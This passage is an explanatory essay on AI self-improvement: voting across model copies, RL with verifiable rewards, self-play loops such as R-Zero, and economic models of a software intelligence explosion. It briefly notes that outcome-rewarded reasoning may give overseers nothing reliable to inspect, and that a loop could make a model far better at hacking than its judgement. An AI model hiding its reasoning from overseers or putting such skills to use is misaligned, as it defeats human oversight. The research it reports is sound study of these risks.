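Voting also requires workers who are right often enough and whose mistakes differ. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* cites Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which covers votes between two options. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. For example, the majority of 101 voters is right about 98 percent of the time if each voter is right 60 percent of the time, but adding voters makes the result worse if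 each is right only 40 percent of the time.

Independence is the harder condition to meet with language models, according to the same note. If one in ten of a model's errors is shared by every copy, the model in the earlier example that began with a 1 percent error rate would have a rate of about 1.2 percent after one cycle, instead of 0.3 percent. Voting does not remove the shared errors, and splitting the question into ten multiplies them. Voting also cannot supply an idea that none of the copies has. A million workers who know only arithmetic would get no closer to inventing Hessian-free optimisation by voting.

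### Testing whether work can be divided

Ought tested division of labour on people before language models were good enough to do the work. In an experiment reported in 2020, the team wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound. Together, the participants identified some of the bad arguments. But they often disagreed about individual steps, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of only a few steps.

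Language models have since completed much longer tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) introduced MAKER, a system that splits a task into tiny steps and has a language model answer each step several times. MAKER was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. By voting across independent samples, MAKER completed them all without an error. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* treats this result as a demonstration of the general principle.

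Voting greatly improves the chance of finishing a puzzle this long. If a model makes an independent mistake on one move in a thousand, it has essentially no chance of finishing alone. If three copies vote on each move, the chance of a perfect run is roughly 4 percent, and with five copies it is roughly 99 percent. A few extra copies at each step can therefore make a very long task feasible, provided that the copies seldom make the same mistake.

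But the Towers of Hanoi has a known method that determines every move, so no worker needs to understand the whole solution. The puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 also came with rules for splitting them up. Yudkowsky never doubted that short-lived workers could carry out a known procedure, and his immortal dog does only that. MAKER's success is good evidence that accumulated errors need not limit a loop when answers are easy to compare. A test of his objection would need a problem whose steps nobody has supplied and whose solution is too complicated for any one worker to learn in the time allowed.

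## What amplify-and-train loops have achieved in language models

Developers now train language models in a loop much like expert iteration, using problems that come without worked solutions. A model attempts each problem many times, often reasoning at length, and an automatic checker marks the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that passed, and the updated model tries again. In studies that followed such loops over several rounds, many of them done in 2026, models usually improved quickly and then levelled off. Some ended up worse than they began, and a few were still improving when the experiments stopped.

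### Attempting, checking and training

This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a computer can check, for example, whether an answer is correct, how many tests a program passes, whether a proof is valid, or how well a design does in a simulator. Such checks helped make reinforcement learning central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

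Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds 4 times. Each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. A common version of the method weights each attempt by the difference between its score and the average, so training makes each right answer more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one less likely with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A loop therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

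The repeated attempts and the checker together provide the amplification. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has about an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent tries, and the checker picks out the correct attempts. Training on those attempts is the distillation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as combining data generation and training in a single loop, without human feedback.

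That last feature is the main difference from iterated amplification, where a person's judgement shapes every answer the next model learns from. In the newer loop, people choose the problems and the check, but the model develops its own reasoning, and often only its answer is checked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answers changed when its written reasoning was cut short, and whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It found that rewarding right answers does not ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer or can be verified by others. Such a loop could take a model past human level without giving an overseer anything reliable to inspect along the way.

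In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied an early form of the loop, inspired by expert iteration, to language models. They had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning before answering, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, retrained the original model on it, and repeated the process. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored 72.5 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for a model 30 times larger and 89 percent for people.

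On its own, the loop stopped improving the model once the model could solve no new problems in its training set, because it learned nothing from the problems it failed. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed problem, asked it to reason towards that answer, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had received no hint. This often improved the results, but it requires known answers, so it cannot help with problems that nobody has solved.

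### Loops that stop improving

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) trains a model without human-written problems or an answer key. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes problems for another copy, the solver. The challenger is rewarded most when the solver's answers to a problem agree about half the time, which suggests that the problem is hard but solvable. The solver then trains on its most common answer to each problem. In the original experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.49 points on maths tests.

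Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran the same loop for ten rounds. The model improved until round three, then declined to well below its starting level. One reason was that the challenger wrote more and more problems with missing or contradictory conditions. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5 percent in round one to 39.5 percent by round five. R-Zero's filter, which keeps problems on which the solver's answers partly agree, made this worse. Only about 28 percent of the problems that passed it were valid, probably because the solver gives scattered answers to impossible problems, which makes them look like hard ones.

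The challenger also generated repetitive problems. By round five, three types of problem made up 59.5 percent of a sample. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it detects it by comparing wording, so it missed repeated problems that were worded differently.

Li and colleagues' own version, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject faulty problems, using labels from a stronger outside model. A frozen copy of the original model then checks for problems that are essentially the same.

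| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Average maths score before training | 46.17 | 46.17 |
| Best score in the first five rounds | 49.10 | 51.64 |
| Score after ten rounds | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Valid problems on which the solver's most common answer was right, round ten | 2% | 55% |

By round ten, R-Zero's solver was training almost entirely on its own mistakes. R-Quest avoided this collapse, but more than half of its total gain came by the end of the first round, and rounds six to ten raised its best score by less than 0.3 points.

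Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, explain why such loops run out. They study models that judge their own answers, and define the generation–verification gap as the improvement a model gets by keeping only the answers it approves of. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time, and approves 80 percent of its right answers but only 40 percent of its wrong ones. About 57 percent of the approved answers are then right, so the gap is 17 points. If training copies the approved answers with some error, the next model's score satisfies

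new score − old score ≥ gap − training error

The gap corresponds to *a*, the gain from amplification, and the training error to *d*, the loss in distillation. Once the model mostly produces answers it rates as good, including wrong ones, its ratings can no longer separate good answers from bad, so the gap closes and the loop reaches a fixed point.

In Song and colleagues' experiments with school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. This took about as long in a model with 72 billion parameters as in one with 7 billion. The answers also became less varied, so the trained models did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts.

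The size of the gap depends on the task. On trivia questions, it was below 1 percentage point even for a model that answered 41 percent of them correctly, because a model that can't produce the right answer usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, the model with the largest gain in the paper's table raised its accuracy from about 9 to 26 percent by selecting among its own answers. Smaller models in the same family gained nothing, because they could not reliably check a finished grid.

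A model may therefore need a minimum level of ability for a loop to get started, a modest version of the universality threshold. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found such a minimum on a set of logic puzzles. The score of a model with 1 billion parameters rose only from 7.8 to 8.4 percent, while a model with 4 billion improved by 31 percent relative to its starting score. The threshold appeared to be a starting accuracy of about 30 percent, below which the model's errors in judging answers outweighed the useful signal. In Song and colleagues' tests, larger models also removed a larger share of their errors by judging their own answers, at least with some judging methods, but their gains still ran out.

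Other loops have followed similar curves. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to search for information, using only training questions that other models had written. The models reached a first peak within about 50 training steps, and later rounds eventually added little or nothing. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to make formal proofs shorter or better organised, and most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds. The model seems to have learned the most common and useful changes early, leaving mainly narrow ones.

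In *Better, Faster* (2026), a small model answering medical questions improved and then declined over five rounds of STaR, perhaps because it trained too heavily on easy examples. A version that collected more hard examples kept improving, but by less each time. This supports the view that the plateau comes partly from a shortage of suitable problems, though collecting more hard ones did not eliminate it.

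### S-shaped curves

A reliable checker with an answer key prevents the kind of collapse that R-Zero suffered, but a training run can still approach a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time measuring how a model's score on new maths problems rises with computing power. They found that the score follows an S-shaped curve:

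R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the computing power used so far. C_mid is the computing power that brings half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one of their fits, B was about 2. At that value, twice C_mid brings 80 percent of the total gain, four times C_mid brings 94 percent, and eight times brings 98 percent.

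In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted the score after 100,000. Progress in that run was smooth enough to forecast, as defenders of continuous takeoff would hope, but it was also heading for a ceiling. Their best method for a model with 8 billion parameters would level off at about 61 percent. Many test questions would still be left to get right, so a lack of them does not fully explain the plateau.

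The ceiling was specific to the model, method and set of problems. A larger model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. Longer reasoning and larger training batches also raised the ceiling, as did permanently removing problems the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time. Some other changes, such as keeping the processors busier, mainly let the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

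One of the largest improvements came from doing the network's final calculation with more precise numbers, which raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent in an early version of the method. As with AlphaGo Zero, a change developers make can produce a jump even if every training run follows a smooth curve.

The early part of a curve may not reveal where the ceiling is. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with one that has no ceiling, where every doubling of computing power adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the first 200 training steps about equally well. By step 350, a model trained only on maths had stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one trained on maths and programming had begun to level off. Predictions were also less reliable on programming and planning tests than on maths. Cheng and colleagues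 note that Meta reported steady gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model in 2026, with no plateau in the fitted trend. Those gains could still level off with further training.

### A loop that kept going

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of continued growth. The team trained a tiny 14-million-parameter network to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards, which is easier for a network because the carrying starts on the left. It could also add slightly longer numbers fairly reliably, so the team had it answer 17-digit sums, trained it on its own answers, moved on to 18 digits, and so on. It reached 100 digits with nearly perfect accuracy and no sign of levelling off, though the team never gave it correct answers for numbers longer than 16 digits.

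With each round, the network could also handle numbers further beyond the longest it had seen, so the team could add more digits at a time. A network that can always handle numbers 10 percent longer than those in its training would get from 16 digits to 100 in about 20 rounds, compared with 84 rounds at one digit per round. On multiplication, a faster schedule of this kind took the network from five-digit to ten-digit numbers in 19 rounds instead of 41. Larger pretrained models sped up even more.

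Harder tasks required filtering out likely errors. When the team wrote sums in the normal order, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds because errors in one round's answers produced more errors in the next, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". Removing suspiciously short answers kept accuracy above 98 percent up to 70 digits. For multiplication, the team trained five networks separately and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. On one kind of problem, a single network was right 31 percent of the time on average, but 93 percent of the agreed answers were right. The networks started from different random settings, so they shared fewer mistakes than copies of one model would.

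R-Zero also relied on agreement, but it collapsed. Lee and colleagues probably avoided this because their own program wrote the problems, so every problem was valid and only slightly harder than the last. They acknowledge that difficulty is hard to define in most real tasks, and that their faster schedule used test results that would not normally be available. Adding 100-digit numbers takes no ideas beyond those needed for 16 digits, so this result, like MAKER's, doesn't test Yudkowsky's objection.

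On less tidy tasks, *MM-Zero* (2026) trained models to reason about images that other models had created. Accuracy was still rising after five rounds, which is a short run, but several other loops had peaked by then.

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both growth and plateaus. If a model solves 20 percent of 10,000 problems, it gets 2,000 correct solutions to learn from. A better model that solves 40 percent gets 4,000, so each improvement provides more training data for the next. Once the model solves nearly all of the problems, another round adds very little. Moving to harder problems can restart the process, as long as the model can already solve some of them. On this account, growth lasts only as long as someone or something can supply suitable problems.

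### Does training add ability or only reliability?

The most important dispute about these loops is whether they teach models to solve problems that were previously beyond them. Researchers try to settle it with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Training can make a model far more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. After training, it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its score on one attempt rises from 5 to 50 percent. But with 128 attempts, the base model solves nearly all the problems, while the trained model still solves only half.

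In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts.

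Lucky guesses did not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read solutions to 25 of the hardest school maths problems that the base model had answered correctly. For 24 of them, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. Guessing is also nearly impossible in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. They concluded that the training they studied mainly helped models find solutions the models could already produce.

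ProRL, a 2025 project, is the best-known evidence on the other side. According to Khatri and colleagues, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, taking special measures to keep its answers varied. The ProRL team reported that this longer training produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. If they are right, the earlier results may be due more to short training runs than to reinforcement learning itself.

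The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that both sides were partly right. Training most often improved performance with one attempt but worsened it with 1,024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Large improvements with many attempts tended to come on tasks where the base model initially had little success.

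Even the BoxNet result does not prove that the model learned anything new. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making a very rare method more common through training also raises the score on 1,024 attempts. They compared the methods that one model used before and after training, with 16 responses to each question. About 13 percent of the trained model's responses used a method absent from the base model's 16. But a method that the base model uses once in a hundred responses has an 85 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

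Ability and reliability are also hard to separate in long tasks. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right 60 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 165 attempts. If training raises each step to 95 percent, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time, although no single step was new to it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making simple skills reliable enough to combine. The model can then start to solve harder problems that were practically out of reach, which provides successes to train on in the next round.

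For takeoff, this matters more than whether an ability is new in principle. AlphaGo Zero kept improving because each improvement made further improvements easier to find. Its training could still be described as making existing play more likely, since a network that plays Go at random has some minute chance of playing a perfect game. If training a language model only makes it better at finding what the base model could already find in a thousand attempts, the loop will stop near that limit, and further progress will have to come from a new base model. But if each round lets the model solve problems that were previously hopeless, the loop could continue for as long as it has harder problems and a good checker.

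Without intermediate steps, a model may never learn to solve a hard problem. If its chance of solving the problem is one in a million, even 1,000 attempts have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning provide no training signal. It argues that standard training therefore gets stuck, but that a well-chosen sequence of problems can extend the limit of what the model can solve.

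Yue and colleagues also found that training a model on a stronger teacher's answers can expand the range of problems it can solve. Iterated amplification relies on this kind of training, but its teacher is a team of copies of the model. To have the same effect, the team would have to solve problems that one copy could not solve even with many attempts. Dividing a problem into parts might make this possible, but these experiments mainly tested repeated attempts.

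The evidence favours Yue and colleagues' account of much of the training done up to 2025, but it does not establish a permanent ceiling. They tested only existing methods, and suggested longer training and better exploration as ways to overcome the limit. Most of the experiments also used small models and far less computing power than the leading companies have. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

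### Cheap checks and uneven growth

These loops work best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A computer cannot so easily check whether a novel is good or whether advice will help. *SARL* (2026) calls this dependence on automatic checks a "bottleneck of verifiability".

A developer can ask another model to judge such work, but the judge's weaknesses then affect the training. Song and colleagues found that a stronger judge widens the gap between what a model produces and what it can select, while a stronger model narrows the gap because its mistakes are harder to spot. So if the judge doesn't improve along with the model, each round will tend to bring less real improvement.

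Training in fields where answers can be checked might also improve skills in other fields. R-Quest trained a model only on maths problems, and the model also gained about 4 points on both programming and general reasoning tests. But Cheng and colleagues found that the same maths training moved two models in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding programming problems improved programming but not everything else. Some transfer happens, but it is too irregular for the rest of a model's abilities to improve at the same pace.

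AI is therefore likely to pass human level at very different times in different fields. In mathematics, where AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026, a loop can continue past the best human work because its checker does not need to surpass people at finding proofs. In fields that rely on judgement, progress beyond human level would depend on something like the human-led team in iterated amplification, or on slow feedback from the world.

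Slower progress in judgement would not necessarily leave people much time to prepare. Some dangerous abilities are easy to check. For example, an attempt to break into a test computer either works or fails. A loop could make a model far better than people at hacking while its judgement about when to use that skill improved much more slowly.

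## When AI systems improve AI research itself

AlphaGo Zero became far better at Go in 40 days, but its learning algorithm, which DeepMind's researchers had designed, did not change during that time. People also choose the method in the newer language-model loops. If AI systems took over this design work, they could change how much a model gains from each cycle, how long a cycle takes, and the point at which the gains stop.

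The most direct effect would be shorter development cycles. If better software halves the computation that a training run needs, the same chips can finish a three-month run in six weeks. Some of the early gains were small. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. Halving the time would take 69 successive gains of that size. Developers could also keep the run at three months and use the saved computation to train a stronger model, which would make the improvement from one model to the next larger.

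A research feedback loop begins when AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three such loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or helps manufacture more of them. The software loop could move fastest because it needs no new factories. Most recent modelling therefore focuses on whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

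### A gradual start to an explosion

Christiano accepts that AI capable of developing better AI "will lead to runaway growth", in a passage that Sammy Martin quotes in *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020). He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what comes first, arguing that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, before it does so radically. On this view, growth could become explosive without a jump at any point.

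A standard model from the economics of innovation shows how. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do. If AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles the AI workforce, and A grows at a rate proportional to

A^(λ − β)

The exponent λ is the return to research effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by about 50 percent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A slows progress by about 30 percent, because the easiest improvements are gone. When the workforce and A both double, progress is therefore about 7 percent faster. With β = 0.75, it is about 10 percent slower.

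The ratio r = λ/β decides between these outcomes. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r, with λ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | 0.93 | 1.11 |
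| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| All ten doublings | about 45 months | about 100 months |

Software ends up 1,024 times as efficient on both paths, and neither path contains a jump. The paths are hard to tell apart at first, since the first two doublings take 11.6 months on one and 12.7 on the other. If the first path continued, the doublings would become so short that A would reach infinity after about 90 months. That is impossible, so a real explosion would have to slow down at some physical or practical limit.

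The starting pace matters as much as r. If the first doubling takes one month instead of six, ten doublings take about 7.5 months on the first path and 17 months on the second. So a feedback loop that is gradually slowing could still transform AI in under a year and a half.

### Models that leave out diminishing returns

Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the argument started from Moore's law, the observation that computing power had doubled roughly every 18 months. He asked what would happen if the chip engineers ran on the chips they designed. If each new generation of chips doubled the engineers' speed, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. In the model above, this sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so parallel work is never wasted and ideas never get harder to find.

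Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated these returns as an open question, asking how much intelligence an AI would gain by reinvesting its intelligence in better algorithms and faster hardware. It discussed human evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs as evidence, and proposed that people on each side write down a curve for the returns and say which curves history rules out. The later estimates of r do something similar for software.

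Martin adapted an equation from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to show the difference between a sudden and a gradual start:

dI/dt = cI + s · f(I) · I²

I is the AI's intelligence, and c is the outside world's effort to improve it. The second term is the AI's own contribution. In Bostrom's version, f jumps from 0 to 1 when the AI becomes able to improve itself. Martin instead has f rise along an S-shaped curve, so weaker AIs already contribute a little. The factor s sets how powerful self-improvement is overall, and a low value makes takeoff slow even if f rises abruptly.

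When f followed a gentle curve, the AI reached the level Martin identifies with AGI after 1.5 units of time, compared with more than 2 when f jumped. Martin then scaled another run so that the economy initially doubled about every 23 years. In the gradual version, successive doublings took 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year, which would count as slow by Christiano's test. In the abrupt version, two doublings took 23 years each and the next took about a year.

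These results show that Christiano's position is consistent, but they are weak evidence that it is right. Martin called the step from intelligence to the economy an "irresponsible assumption", and he used the second set of parameters he tried. AGI arrives earlier in the gradual version because Martin holds the required level of intelligence fixed and adds help from weaker AIs, which is the assumption Yudkowsky disputes. Martin's equation, like Yudkowsky's original, has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so the explosion is built into the equation.

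### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If both triple every year, r is 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates with a new one. The last column below applies each central estimate to the earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of six months.

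| Where the data come from | Central estimate of r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 91 months |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 53 months |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 45 months |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 42 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 29 months |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research and the supply of computing power was growing quickly. If that growth caused some of the gains, r would be lower for AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips.

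Forethought, a research organisation, published two papers on this in 2025. In the first, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4 and argued that automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion. The second, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models progress from the point when AI can fully automate AI research. Its main inputs are the initial speed-up, r, the penalty for working in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that software gains would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten.

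Davidson and Houlden cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess about what a million-fold improvement in software would mean. A company might go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million much more capable ones at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their own model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Its central forecast is that progress would be very fast but continuous throughout.

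### Work that still needs people

These forecasts begin with full automation, but AI will probably take over research one task at a time. Suppose research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI does its share almost instantly while people move to the rest. Once AI can do half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore multiplies the speed by ten, just as going from 0 to 90 does. A steady rise in the share of automated work could speed up research modestly for years and then sharply.

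Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models the gradual phase. In the model, AI trained with more computing power and better software can do a larger share of tasks across the economy. AI then contributes to research on chips and software, and to the output that pays for further training. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. That is slow enough for people to see AI transforming work before it can do everything, but many laws and safety standards take longer to agree on.

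Tadepalli argues that simple models of r do not capture the importance of tasks AI cannot do at all. These models treat research as a quantity of labour, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks.

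A self-sustaining software explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers has to cover a growing number of tasks. Tadepalli finds that a doubling of research effort doubles efficiency about 1.07 times, barely above the break-even point of 1. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45. The capability figure is based on how quickly AI has become able to complete longer tasks, and on an estimate that each doubling of task length lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

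To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency growth would narrow the uncertainty more than better measurements of any other input.

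In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the same problem using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. In a survey by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the company's engineers reported getting about four times as much done with AI. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the reported increase works out to about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

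Their threshold depends heavily on how fast software improves. They assume that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the factor at about six. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold falls from 15 to about 9 percent, almost exactly the return they estimated. A factor of ten, another estimate they list, would lower it to about 7 percent. Their calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what researchers need to measure than for judging whether an explosion has begun.

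Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, in which AI accelerates progress for a while and then runs into something it cannot improve. Suppose training involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 percent, and making it a thousand times cheaper cuts it by just under 50 percent. The gains are large at first and then almost stop, unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

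A spurt in AI progress could also be confined to tasks whose results a computer can check, which include many in AI research. Economic growth would then be a poor warning sign of an acceleration inside AI companies. But the gains could still spread if a system good only at narrow optimisation discovered a much better way for AI to learn.

### Whether experiments hold research back

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need many chips. If an AI company had a million automated researchers but a fixed supply of chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

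Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They gathered estimates of wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. They used the companies' responses to this change to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is high if one input can easily replace the other and zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

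Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. When they counted it directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace it easily. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest model, the elasticity was about zero. Computing power had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so quickly that each experiment at that scale had become more expensive relative to wages. An explosion looks possible under the first measure. Under the second, it would require new ideas to come so easily that even a fixed team of people would make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

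The evidence is too weak to show which of the two versions is correct. It consists of 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and many of the wages and prices are rough estimates. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a large change over time could invalidate both results.

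One reply to the objection is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. If a company can learn what it needs from a model a thousandth the size of its largest one, it can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would use. But a fixed advantage only postpones the bottleneck, because the number of experiments still limits progress. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from each experiment.

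AI seems to be getting better at deciding what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions that Claude and human researchers made in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. These figures do not measure how much computing power the better decisions would save.

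Researchers call this skill at choosing experiments and judging results "research taste". It is central to the model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, which defines research effort as taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run. In the model, AI first automates coding, which leaves computing power as the main limit on experiments. Meanwhile, the taste of AI systems improves with the computing power and software used to train them. AI systems replace the worst human researchers first, so the company's average taste rises slowly, then much faster as everyone comes to rely on AI judgement. Progress in the model therefore starts gradually but can still speed up sharply.

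*Research is exploration* questions whether taste can improve so independently of experiments, arguing that taste comes from seeing how experiments turn out and goes out of date as research moves into unfamiliar areas. An AI that understood today's methods perfectly might still judge very different methods poorly. It would need new experiments to judge them well, so better taste would reduce but not eliminate the need for computing power.

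A related problem is that some software improvements help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the computing power used for training (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms (A). If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. In past measurements, the algorithms would look enormously productive because companies were adding chips all along.

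*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing power, which rules out a software-only explosion. The model is useful for estimating how a chip shortage would slow AI down if that assumption is right, but it is not evidence that such an explosion cannot happen.

### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

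The most direct evidence so far on the feedback loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

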